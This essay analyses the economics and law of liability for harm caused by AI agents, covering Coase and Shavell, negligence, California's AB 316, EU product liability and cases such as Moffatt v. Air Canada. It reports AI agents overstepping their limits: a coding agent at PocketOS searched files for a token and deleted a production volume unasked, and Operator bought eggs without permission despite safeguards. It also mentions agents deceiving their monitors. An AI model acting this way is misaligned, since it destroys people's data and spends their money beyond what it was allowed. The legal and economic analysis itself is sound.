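The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if the law is clear about who is liable, and the parties can make and enforce a deal at no cost, they will reach the cheapest result whoever is liable. His example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbor's land and eat the crops. Galiani adds numbers to this example in *AI at Your Side*. If the rancher is liable, he pays $100 in damages per steer and keeps only the steers worth more to him than that. If he is not liable, the farmer can pay him up to $100 to give up a steer, so he keeps the same ones. In both cases the herd ends at three steers.

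In the example, a liable deployer could pay the developer $350 to take the precaution and stop taking its own. The deployer's total would fall from $1,400 to $1,350, and the developer would make $50. Any price between $300 and $400 would benefit both, but if negotiating and checking cost more than $100, they would not make a deal. Checking is harder than negotiating because a dishonest developer could take the $350 and skip the work, and since an accident is unlikely either way, the deployer would usually notice nothing for years.

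Third parties can't bargain at all. If nobody were liable, the customer at the top of the gym's waiting list would have had to find OpenClaw's creator and pay him for a safeguard before knowing that anyone in the queue was using an agent. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that bargaining will work even between companies, because experiments have not adequately confirmed Coase's result and an agent's unpredictability makes the risk hard to price. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, are more willing to let contracts divide the risk between providers and users, but they say legislators and courts must first settle who is liable when there is no contract. Cursor's standard terms put such losses on the user, and they don't appear to have been negotiated with each customer.

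### How much the agent is used

People can also reduce accidents by doing less of whatever causes them. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) separates the level of care from the level of activity. Under a negligence rule, a motorist who drives carefully owes nothing when he hits a pedestrian, so he has no reason to consider the risk to pedestrians when deciding whether to drive. A strictly liable motorist pays for every accident, so he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than its full expected cost.

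In the invented example, a 1 percent chance of loss remains after the developer has taken care. This loss averages $1,000 a year, and under negligence it falls on the third party. Suppose a deployer would gain $800 a year from the agent and the developer passes on its costs. Under negligence the price rises by $300 and the deployer buys the agent, even though its total cost to all parties is $1,300. Under strict liability the price rises by $1,300 and the deployer doesn't buy it. This difference could be large for AI agents, because a company can run thousands of copies of one. A court can judge whether the company set them up carefully, but could hardly judge how many the company should have run.

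Strict liability can also discourage use of an agent when no precaution would prevent the harm. If no precaution existed in the example, a strictly liable deployer would still face $2,000 a year in expected damages, and would use the agent only for work worth more than that. *How to Count AIs* argues that holding a person responsible provides no deterrence when preventing the harm was impracticable, which is true of care but not of activity levels.

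When the victims are the seller's own customers, the need for liability depends largely on what they know about the risk. Shavell uses the example of food poisoning in restaurants. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, they avoid the dirty ones and liability is unnecessary. If they know only the average risk, they cannot tell which restaurants are cleaner, so a restaurant that improves its kitchen cannot charge more for its meals, and all of them stay dirty. Buyers of coding agents are probably closer to the second case. After several publicized deletions, they know that agents sometimes destroy data, but they have few ways to compare the records of different products. Shavell concludes that in such a market courts should not accept the defense that the customer knowingly took the risk.

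Strict liability also has a weakness when victims can affect the risk. A pedestrian who can always claim compensation has no reason to walk less. Shavell proves that no rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. The choice of rule then depends on whose activity it matters more to control. Strict liability is the easy choice when the victims could have done nothing useful to reduce the risk, as with the drivers who came to collect cars from PocketOS's customers.

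### Deployers who cannot pay

All of this assumes that the liable party has the money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has.

Suppose the deployer in the example is strictly liable and has only $30,000. Its precaution lowers the chance of loss by 1.5 percentage points, so it saves

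1.5% × $30,000 = $450

in expected liability. The precaution costs $900, so the deployer takes none. The third party can expect to lose $1,400 a year that nobody will repay. Bargaining no longer helps either. The developer's precaution is now worth exactly $300 to the deployer, which is what it costs, so there is no gain to share. The total is back at $2,000, as if nobody were liable.

Negligence works somewhat better than strict liability against a defendant with few assets, because taking proper care removes the liability. If only the deployer could act, it would need more than $60,000 in assets for the $900 precaution to be worthwhile under strict liability, but only $45,000 under negligence. With $30,000, it would not take the precaution under either rule. It would also have little reason to buy liability insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses it would never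 have to pay. This is one argument for making insurance compulsory.

Lawmakers can also make someone else pay the rest. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) cites a finding by the economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier that it may be desirable to make a manufacturer pay whatever its product's users cannot. In the example, the developer would owe the missing $70,000. Its $300 precaution would then save it $700 in expected damages, so it would take care and the total would fall to $1,300 again.

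The incentive also weakens when victims cannot work out whom to sue. If only one victim in four traces the loss to the developer, the precaution saves a strictly liable developer only $250, so the developer will not spend $300 on it. Shavell proposes setting damages equal to the harm divided by the probability that the injurer will have to pay. Here damages would rise to $400,000, which restores the incentive if the developer has that much.

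Higher damages might also bring more small cases to court. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how Operator, an experimental agent from OpenAI, spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards to prevent this. Few people would go to court over $31.43, or over the gym customer's place in the queue, which was worth even less. If the same fault affected a million customers, the total loss would be considerable, but each customer would still have little reason to sue.

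### What each party knows

The parties in the example knew all the probabilities and costs, but the parties around a real agent each know different things. The developer sees failures across many customers and can change the product for all of them. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) regards the developer as generally the least-cost avoider for this reason and because it can spread the cost through its prices. The deployer sets the permissions, and the user knows how much damage a mistake in the task could do. Third parties often do not know that an agent is involved, so Herbosch argues that leaving the loss with them gives them an incentive they cannot act on.

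One proposal is that deployers should bear more responsibility the more they know about an AI tool's risks. A doctor who knows the tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should bear more of the cost than one whose supplier withheld the rate. This would also give developers a reason to publish what they know.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) divides responsibility more finely, for a system in which independent bodies certify agents. The agent's provider is responsible for actions outside the agent's authority and for missing logs. The platform on which the agent acts is responsible for careless security, and the account holder for malicious instructions or for knowingly overriding warnings. In the PocketOS case, Cursor would be responsible for the unrequested deletion and Railway possibly for the weak token controls. PocketOS would apparently not be responsible for leaving a powerful token where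 the agent could find it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on Shavell's work, holds that when several parties can each reduce a risk, a rule that leaves one of them without liability encourages that party to do too little. If that is right, leaving PocketOS without liability is a flaw in the scheme.

Railway was probably the cheapest cost avoider in that case. Extending its existing undo feature to the API protected every customer, regardless of which agent they used or how badly they stored their tokens. People who debate only whether developers or deployers should pay can overlook a party like Railway.

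Whoever keeps the records also influences who pays. A claimant under a negligence rule must show what the other side did or failed to do, and the evidence is often in the defendant's logs. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of how a person and an agent interacted is truly unavailable, but adds that missing evidence is not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logging. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, examines a related problem in medicine, where a developer can design both the recommendation and the record that a later claim will depend on. He finds that the best rule depends on what the record can show, and may be negligence, strict liability, no liability or something in between.

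### AI agents as a principal-agent problem

Economists call the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when you can't fully observe what they do the principal-agent problem. The principal, the person who delegates, usually relies on monitoring and on rewards or penalties. Gabison and Xian apply this to language-model agents and find both remedies weaker than with people. Nobody can write instructions that cover every situation, and rewards and penalties work only if the principal understands what influences the agent's behavior. Monitoring is expensive, and sycophancy and deception can make it less reliable, since the agent may tell the principal what they want to hear. Gabison and Xian argue that principals could face liability for choosing an agent carelessly or failing to supervise it. That would give deployers a reason to watch their agents, but it would not directly make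 developers build better ones.

De Chiara and colleagues study this trade-off in a mathematical model. A professional, such as a doctor, must choose between a safe option and a risky one that may harm someone else. An AI system recommends one, but its advice may be a hallucination, a plausible output with no sound basis. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but the professional cannot see how much it spends. The professional can pay to check the advice, but the check detects a hallucination only some of the time.

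If the professional is liable, he has the right incentives to check and to choose well, but the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy, because the professional won't pay more for accuracy he cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the professional checks too little. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the professional liable is better only where checking is critical. Once the technology is accurate enough to do without checking, the developer should be liable, so the best rule can change as AI improves. In their model, better technology can also do harm by ending supervision while it is still worth having. A compromise is to make the developer liable only if the professional checked, but a court would then need proof that he did.

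The model contains no data, and it assumes that a person makes the final decision. The agent at PocketOS deleted the volume without anyone checking the command. When agents act this quickly, people supervise them mostly by choosing their permissions beforehand. A court can verify a permission setting more easily than it can verify whether somebody read an output carefully.

Developers may have some reason to invest in safety even when they are not liable for accidents. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a provider sells access to its model to competing firms that bear all the costs of accidents. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety and then negotiates a fee with each firm. A safer model saves the firms money, so the provider may recover some of its spending through the fees. This is another form of Coase's bargain, and it too is weaker if the firms cannot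 tell how safe the model is. It also does not protect third parties whose losses the firms do not have to pay for.

### The case against heavy liability

Heavy liability could keep useful agents off the market. Herbosch takes this risk seriously because some of an agent's benefits go to people who neither make it nor pay for it. Early self-driving cars, for instance, provide experience that makes later cars safer. Suppose the agent in the example is worth $800 a year to its deployer and another $600 to everyone else. Running it is worth $1,400 in total and costs $1,300, so it should run, but under strict liability the deployer would refuse to pay $1,300 for a benefit of $800.

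Lowering the damages would shift the loss to victims, who can do nothing about it. Herbosch's alternative is to keep strict liability and have society carry part of the cost through subsidies or insurance schemes. If a public fund paid 60 percent of the damages in the example, the price would rise by only $700 and the deployer would buy the agent. The developer would still take care, because its precaution would save it $400. If the fund paid more than 70 percent, the developer would stop taking care. The argument applies only where the wider benefits are real, and a developer asking for a subsidy will naturally overstate them.

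Another reply is that society would lose nothing by forgoing some of this deployment. In an economic model of AI products, Chen finds that raising liability for ordinary accidents above the actual harm can reduce excessive autonomy in those products and make society better off, even if companies then spend less on research. Regulation can work better for extreme risks, where the harm may be too large for full liability to be practical.

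Critics also worry that heavy liability favors large firms, which can afford lawyers, insurance and the occasional large payment. The judgment-proof problem, however, favors firms with few assets. When the deployer is strictly liable and makes no deal with the developer, a deployer with ample assets bears $1,400 a year in precautions and expected damages. A deployer with only $30,000 takes no care and bears $600 in expected damages, which gives it a cost advantage at its victims' expense. Large companies can gain the same advantage by putting risky work into small subsidiaries or buying it from small suppliers.

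Requiring everyone to hold enough assets or insurance would remove the advantage. But Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such requirements can exclude people with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. The complaint about large firms is therefore stronger against these requirements than against liability itself.

The hardest case is the open-weight developer, who publishes a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. This developer does not see failures across customers, cannot withdraw or repair copies already downloaded and, if the model is free, cannot spread the cost of accidents through its price. Much of the reasoning for treating a developer as the cheapest cost avoider therefore fails. The company that builds an agent on the model, or hosts it for others, is often better placed to prevent harm.

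An open-weight developer controls training, testing and the decision to publish, and it knows before publishing that it will not be able to monitor use. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares three options for a model that could also help attackers: withholding it, giving limited access first, and releasing it at once. Full liability can be best when the period of limited access gives enough time to prepare, but a shorter period with partial liability may be better when delay has serious drawbacks. For open weights, this favors liability for what the developer could have found and fixed before release. Strict liability for everything that strangers later do with the copies would mostly reduce the number of models published, which is desirable only if the models it keeps from being published would have caused more harm than good.

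## How the law attributes an agent's error to a person or company

To recover a loss caused by an agent's error, a claimant has to bring a recognized type of claim, prove each of its elements, and show a kind of loss that it covers. The claim can fail on any of these points, even when everyone agrees on what the agent did and even if the defendant could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost.

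Courts have decided few cases about AI agents so far, so lawyers mostly predict the results from statutes and older cases. One of the fullest predictions for England and Wales is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs, published it on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). LawtechUK says the statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that the drafters consulted, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement does not bind judges, but that they have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets.

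### Vicarious liability

An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong. In English law, the victim must prove that the employee committed a legal wrong, that the relationship was employment or something close to it, and that the wrong was closely connected with the work. This looks like a natural rule for AI agents because they now do a lot of work that employees used to do.

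The Taskforce concluded that vicarious liability cannot apply to an AI system's own errors. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a legal wrong for which an employer could be liable. The employer is still vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI negligently. If an engineer carelessly gives an agent the wrong password, the engineer's employer pays for the resulting damage. If the engineer took reasonable care and the agent still made a mistake, the employer is not vicariously liable.

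Several scholars would solve this problem by analogy. Anat Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, proposes treating whoever uses an AI system as its principal, who would be strictly liable for the harm it causes, as an employer is for an employee's wrongs. Mihailis Diamantis (2023), in *Employed Algorithms*, would count an algorithm as a company's employee if the company substantially controls and benefits from it. He warns that companies can otherwise reduce their liability by replacing workers with software. This is a strong argument, because it is odd that a company is liable when its clerk carelessly deletes a customer's records but might not be when an AI agent it chose with care deletes them.

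To apply the analogy, courts need a way to decide when an agent has done wrong, since employers do not pay for every harm their employees cause. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission suggested that courts hold an autonomous system that replaces a human helper to the standard the law sets for the human. Once such systems outperform people, courts would instead compare the system with others on the market. This test would work well enough for the PocketOS deletion, because a competent engineer does not delete a storage volume on a guess, but it would be harder to apply to a task that no person has done.

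Treating an AI agent as an employee would mainly help third parties recover losses from the company that deploys it. If the law treated PocketOS as the agent's employer, PocketOS might be liable to others for the deletion, but that would not help it recover its own loss. Diamantis's test might also cover Cursor and Anthropic, since both control how the agent behaves and earn money from it. A court would then have to decide which of the three companies was the employer, or whether all of them were.

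### Negligence

Without vicarious liability, most victims who have no contract must show that a person or company was itself careless. The Taskforce saw "no conceptual reason" why negligence could not apply to AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's view that careless users will probably be liable for foreseeable harm. In the Taskforce's view, developers of narrow applications may often owe a duty of care to the people their products affect, while developers of general-purpose models will usually be less exposed if someone else put the model to an unforeseeable or poorly tested use. According to Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce also thought that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does by itself.

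In a case like PocketOS, this would probably make Cursor a more obvious defendant than Anthropic, because Cursor sells a product specifically for coding and decides when that product stops for approval. But Anthropic could hardly argue that coding is an unforeseeable use of its model.

The California Assembly's legislative analysis *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes a hypothetical case. XYZ Corp. makes navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, it skips several recommended safety checks and never properly tests how the software handles construction zones. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates and severely injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian has to prove that XYZ owed the public a duty of care, that a reasonable software company would have done the tests, that skipping them was a substantial factor in the crash, and that the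 crash caused the injuries.

The example is an easy one because XYZ cut corners. If it had tested the software with reasonable thoroughness, the pedestrian would lose the negligence claim despite suffering the same injuries. An agent's mistake does not by itself prove carelessness, since all current agents make mistakes. The claimant needs to identify a precaution that somebody should have taken. The Taskforce's examples of carelessness by professionals, which are a useful guide for deployers, include choosing an unsuitable tool, testing it inadequately and failing to check its output. A professional can also be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

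Causation is another obstacle, because it may be impossible to establish why a model chose a particular action. The Taskforce considered this no worse than the difficulties courts already handle in other fields, but CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026) quotes Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, as wanting it to be easier to prove what caused AI harm. A claimant often doesn't need to know the model's reasons. For example, Crane could show which command deleted the volume and which token authorized it without knowing why the agent sent the command.

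Normally the claimant must prove that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. English law relaxes this rule when several careless parties contributed to one harm and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The claimant may then need to prove only that a party "materially contributed to the damage". The Taskforce saw no reason in principle why this exception could not apply to AI.

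Suppose a hospital's server fails at 1,000 requests a second, and five companies carelessly let their agents send it 300 each. The server fails under the combined 1,500, and a patient is harmed. Each company can argue that the server would have failed without its requests, because the other four sent 1,200, and that its own 300 would not have caused the failure alone. All five could escape liability under the ordinary "but for" test, which requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. A test based on whether each company materially contributed to the harm would prevent this.

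PocketOS would not need this rule. The deletion required the agent's command, the token's excessive powers, and an API that deleted volumes immediately, so each passes the ordinary test. It would be harder to prove that the party behind each one had been careless.

English law comes closest to strict liability for services in non-delegable duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely or an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. The hospital or employer can give the task to someone else but keeps the legal responsibility. The Taskforce thought a hospital would probably be liable if an AI agent it used harmed a patient, even if the hospital had not been negligent in using the agent. This produces much the same result as Lior's analogy, but only in relationships where the law already imposes such a duty. The drivers at the rental counters and the customer on the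 gym's waiting list were not obviously in such a relationship.

### The defense that the AI acted alone

A defendant may admit that its agent caused the harm but argue that the agent's decision was an independent event that broke the chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the injury. US courts accept a similar argument when an unforeseeable act by another person intervenes. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars this defense for AI. It added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, under which a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not assert "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

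No court had tested such a defense, and the California Assembly's analysis calls the bill "largely preemptive". Defendants in AI cases had relied on other arguments, such as free speech and the federal immunity for online platforms. Supporters did not want to wait for years of appeals to settle the point. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) presents the law as a guardrail against dangers such as chatbots that have coaxed children into self-harm. Plaintiffs have since begun to cite the law in suits against AI developers.

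TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, objected that the bill risked creating strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. In response, the Senate amended the bill so that defendants can still offer any other affirmative defense, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity was at fault. XYZ could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen the road closure, or that the car's manufacturer should have fitted a manual override, but not that the software itself decided to accelerate.

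With that amendment, TechNet's fear looks exaggerated, because the plaintiff still has to prove everything that the claim requires. The law may change less than its supporters hoped, because a defendant can still argue that the agent's action was unforeseeable. Judges will have to separate that argument from the forbidden argument that the agent acted on its own, and a good defense lawyer will make that hard. The section's most definite effect may be that a jury can't assign a share of the fault to an AI system, which is presumably neither a person nor an entity.

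### Dividing the loss among defendants

When several parties are at fault, a court has to decide how much each one owes. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any of them, and that party then has to recover the others' shares. Under several liability, each pays only its own share. California has mixed the two since 1986. Any defendant at fault for an injury can be liable for all of the medical bills and lost wages, but only for its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

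Suppose a court awards $100,000 and finds a deployer 80 percent at fault and a developer 20 percent. If the deployer has no money, the victim collects the full $100,000 from the developer under joint and several liability. Under several liability, the victim collects only $20,000 from the developer and bears the remaining $80,000 loss.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a law on automated decisions, requires courts hearing certain discrimination claims to allocate relative fault between developers and deployers. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, as Ogletree Deakins reports, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, advertised, documented or otherwise provided for. The law replaces a 2024 act that Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*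 describes as imposing joint and several liability.

The law also voids any contract clause that makes a deployer cover the cost of the developer's own discrimination, or the reverse. There is an exception for the developer if it gave the required information and the deployer used the system for something it was not meant to do. That information includes the system's known limitations and the circumstances in which nobody should use it, so the exception gives developers a reason to tell deployers what they know.

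These rules apply only to discrimination in decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. They would not help the customer at the gym, because the law expressly excludes routine scheduling, and they do not cover deleted databases. They are still a useful model of how a legislature can divide the loss between the two companies and stop the stronger one from passing its share back to the other.

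### What the FTC chairman said about agents

Public authorities can also act against a company whose agent does harm. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 that AI agents are not independent actors, according to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026). He promised to resist "anthropomorphizing of these tools" and compared an agent to a hammer whose user should bear the consequences.

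Ferguson also predicted that the audit trails of recent incidents would show that people had told the agents to do what they did. That may be right in some cases, but nobody told the agent at PocketOS to delete anything. The agent also searched other files for a password, which a hammer can't do. Companies may still be responsible, but the comparison with a hammer doesn't establish that. The argument needs a reason such as careless design or excessive permissions.

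The comparison also suggests that the user is more responsible than the developer. This matches Ferguson's earlier position on Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) recalls in *A view from DC* that Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr in 2024, because he objected to punishing a developer for what others might do with a general tool. The FTC later cancelled the order under Ferguson's chairmanship. The two positions are compatible because the developer was running the agent itself in several of the recent incidents. It is less certain whether the FTC would pursue a developer over a customer's agent.

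The remarks are not a ruling or a regulation, but the FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety evaluator METR. To prove that a practice is unfair, the agency must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, but it does not have to show that the company intended the injury. Victims cannot bring such a case themselves, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling took away the FTC's main means of getting them refunds through the courts.

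Intent is a bigger obstacle under laws against hacking. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that this requirement makes hacking laws poorly suited to agents. If Andrew only asked whether he could move up the waiting list, it would be hard to prove that he meant to interfere with another customer's booking.

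### What an agent says and buys

Attribution is simpler when an AI agent makes a promise or a purchase. A company that sends a human agent to buy something has to honor the deal if the agent had authority to make it, or if the company led the seller to believe so. Software can't be an agent in this legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so the program's messages count as that person's own. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms.

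A deployer may have fewer defenses for an AI agent's error than an employer has for an employee's. It can't easily argue that the agent exceeded its authority if the seller received an ordinary order from the deployer's account. When OpenAI's Operator bought a reporter eggs for $31.43 without permission, the shop could probably keep the money, and the reporter's complaint would be against OpenAI.

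The best-known case about a chatbot's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him that he could pay the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page of the site, which the chatbot had linked to, customers could not get the reduction after they had traveled. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

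Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

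Rivers decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, a claim for careless false statements, and did not find that the chatbot had changed the contract. The decision is therefore narrower than the rule many commentators draw from it, that a chatbot's promises bind a company. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but the same reasoning is likely to succeed elsewhere. The Taskforce concluded that an English company may be liable for a chatbot's misleading answer if the company adopted it, authorized it or held it out as its own, according to SCL. A company that puts a chatbot on its own website to answer customers will find it hard to deny that it did at least one of these.

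Agency law can also reach developers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software screened applications for many employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring decisions to it. The theory works because the agent is Workday, a company with assets, and not its software.

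Courts have less guidance on what happens when an agent makes an absurd deal. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited the other's mistake, the court considered what the programmer of the first side's software had known. This made sense because he had written fixed rules for the software to follow. Nobody writes the individual steps of an agent that runs on a language model, so a court may find that no person knew anything relevant.

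Contract law also does little for third parties, such as the customer at the top of the gym's waiting list, because nobody has promised them anything.

### Product liability in Europe

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The European Union has extended this rule to software in Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, and the 1985 directive continues to apply to older products. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or as an online service. A developer cannot avoid liability to victims through its contract terms.

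The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In assessing this, a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. If the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

Several presumptions then make the proof easier. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If there is a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

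Another presumption is particularly suited to AI. If the technology is so complex that the claimant faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link, even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The court must then presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

If someone asks an agent to rename a folder of holiday pictures and it deletes them all, this is probably an obvious malfunction, so the pictures' owner would not have to explain what went wrong inside the model. However, the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, and only individuals can claim.

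| Loss | Within the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Injury from a wrong dose that an agent ordered | Yes | Personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm |
| Holiday pictures that an agent deleted | Yes, chiefly the cost of recovering them | Data with no professional use |
| The law professor's syllabus and lecture notes | No | Data with a professional use |
| PocketOS's production database | No | Data with a professional use, and the claimant is a company |
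| The $31.43 that Operator spent on eggs | No | Purely financial loss |
| The place on the gym's waiting list | No | No damage to a person, property or data |

The directive therefore does not cover a firm's lost business data, both because only individuals can claim and because it excludes data used for work. Even a self-employed person, who can claim as an individual, gets nothing for such data. Legislators were stricter about data than about physical property. Physical property is excluded only if it is used exclusively for work, so a laptop used both at home and at work is covered, but data used even partly for work is excluded. Most of the publicized deletions by coding agents have involved work data, so the directive would not cover those losses.

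The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity, which may protect OpenClaw's creator. But a company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for any defects that software introduces.

The directive also largely does not cover deployers, because it places liability on manufacturers, importers and others who supply the product. A company that gave a sound agent too many permissions would not be liable under it unless the company had substantially modified the product. If the agent was also defective, the deployer's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, although the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the deployer.

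In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have filled some of these gaps. It would have covered fault-based claims by individuals and companies against both developers and deployers. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims with these claims depend on the law of each member state.

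English law does not go as far as the new directive. According to SCL, the Taskforce concluded that strict product liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 typically applies only where the AI is part of a tangible product, though the Law Commission is reviewing the rules. The act could therefore cover an injury caused by a household robot's software, but usually not one caused through an online agent.

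In the United States, the answer varies by state and by case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over a chatbot app after her son's death, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas it expressed. A claimant who has lost only money or data would face a further obstacle.

### Losses that are only financial

In most US states, the economic loss rule prevents people from recovering purely financial losses in negligence or product liability. They can recover for an injury or damage to their property, and for the financial loss that results. If a product simply fails to work, the buyer has to rely on the contract.

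English law has a similar rule. In the 1973 case *Spartan Steel v. Martin*, a contractor carelessly cut the cable that supplied electricity to a factory. The factory recovered the £368 in value lost by the metal in its furnace and the £400 profit it would have made on that metal. It did not recover the £1,767 profit it would have made by processing four more batches during the power cut, because the contractor had not damaged those batches.

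Judges justify the rule mainly on the grounds that a single careless act can cause financial loss to an almost unlimited number of people, and that parties who deal with each other can divide the risk in their contract. The California Supreme Court relied heavily on the first reason in 2019, when it rejected claims by local businesses that had lost customers after a gas leak led thousands of residents to leave the area.

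The rule is a serious problem for people who lose money through an AI agent. The rental companies that spent a Saturday without their bookings lost time and trade, and a negligence claim against Cursor or Railway would probably fail for that reason alone. PocketOS could argue that the deletion damaged its property, but courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property for this purpose. The second reason for the rule, that parties can divide the risk by contract, is also weak here. PocketOS had contracts with its suppliers, but the rental companies had none with Cursor or Railway.

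Moffatt could recover a purely financial loss because the law makes an exception for careless statements to someone who reasonably relies on them. Some courts make another exception if the defendant broke a duty that exists apart from the contract. Delta Air Lines used this argument against CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update had crashed the airline's computers. In 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass. An agent that enters a stranger's system might expose its deployer to a similar claim, though a trespass claim may raise the question of intent again.

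### Strict liability and proof

Legislatures could extend strict liability to all harm from AI agents. US courts already impose it on abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which are not in common use and create a high risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Coding agents are probably too widely used to qualify. Lior's analogy with employers avoids this problem because it does not depend on agents being unusually dangerous, and victims would not have to identify a careless person.

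The law professor Ryan Calo has long warned that strict liability may not be enough. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), he pointed out that courts usually require some foreseeability even when liability is strict, and that useful machines increasingly behave in ways their makers did not foresee. Calo's *Is the Law Ready for Driverless Cars?* (2018) gives the example of a hybrid car that has the goal of using less fuel and some freedom to experiment. It discovers that starting the day with a full battery is more efficient, so it runs its engine overnight in the garage, and the fumes kill the family. The maker could argue that it had foreseen crashes but not this kind of harm.

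The problem is more serious the more narrowly a court describes the harm. Nobody may have predicted that an agent would find that token in that file and delete that volume, but anyone who sells coding agents in 2026 can foresee that one will sometimes delete something important. As such incidents accumulate, developers will find it harder to call the next one unforeseeable, which should also help claimants in negligence.

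Under strict liability, the victim would still have to prove that an agent caused the damage and whose agent it was. A court can order a defendant to hand over records that show this, but the customer at the gym would first have had to know whom to sue.

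## The Hugging Face intrusion and the lawsuits against OpenAI

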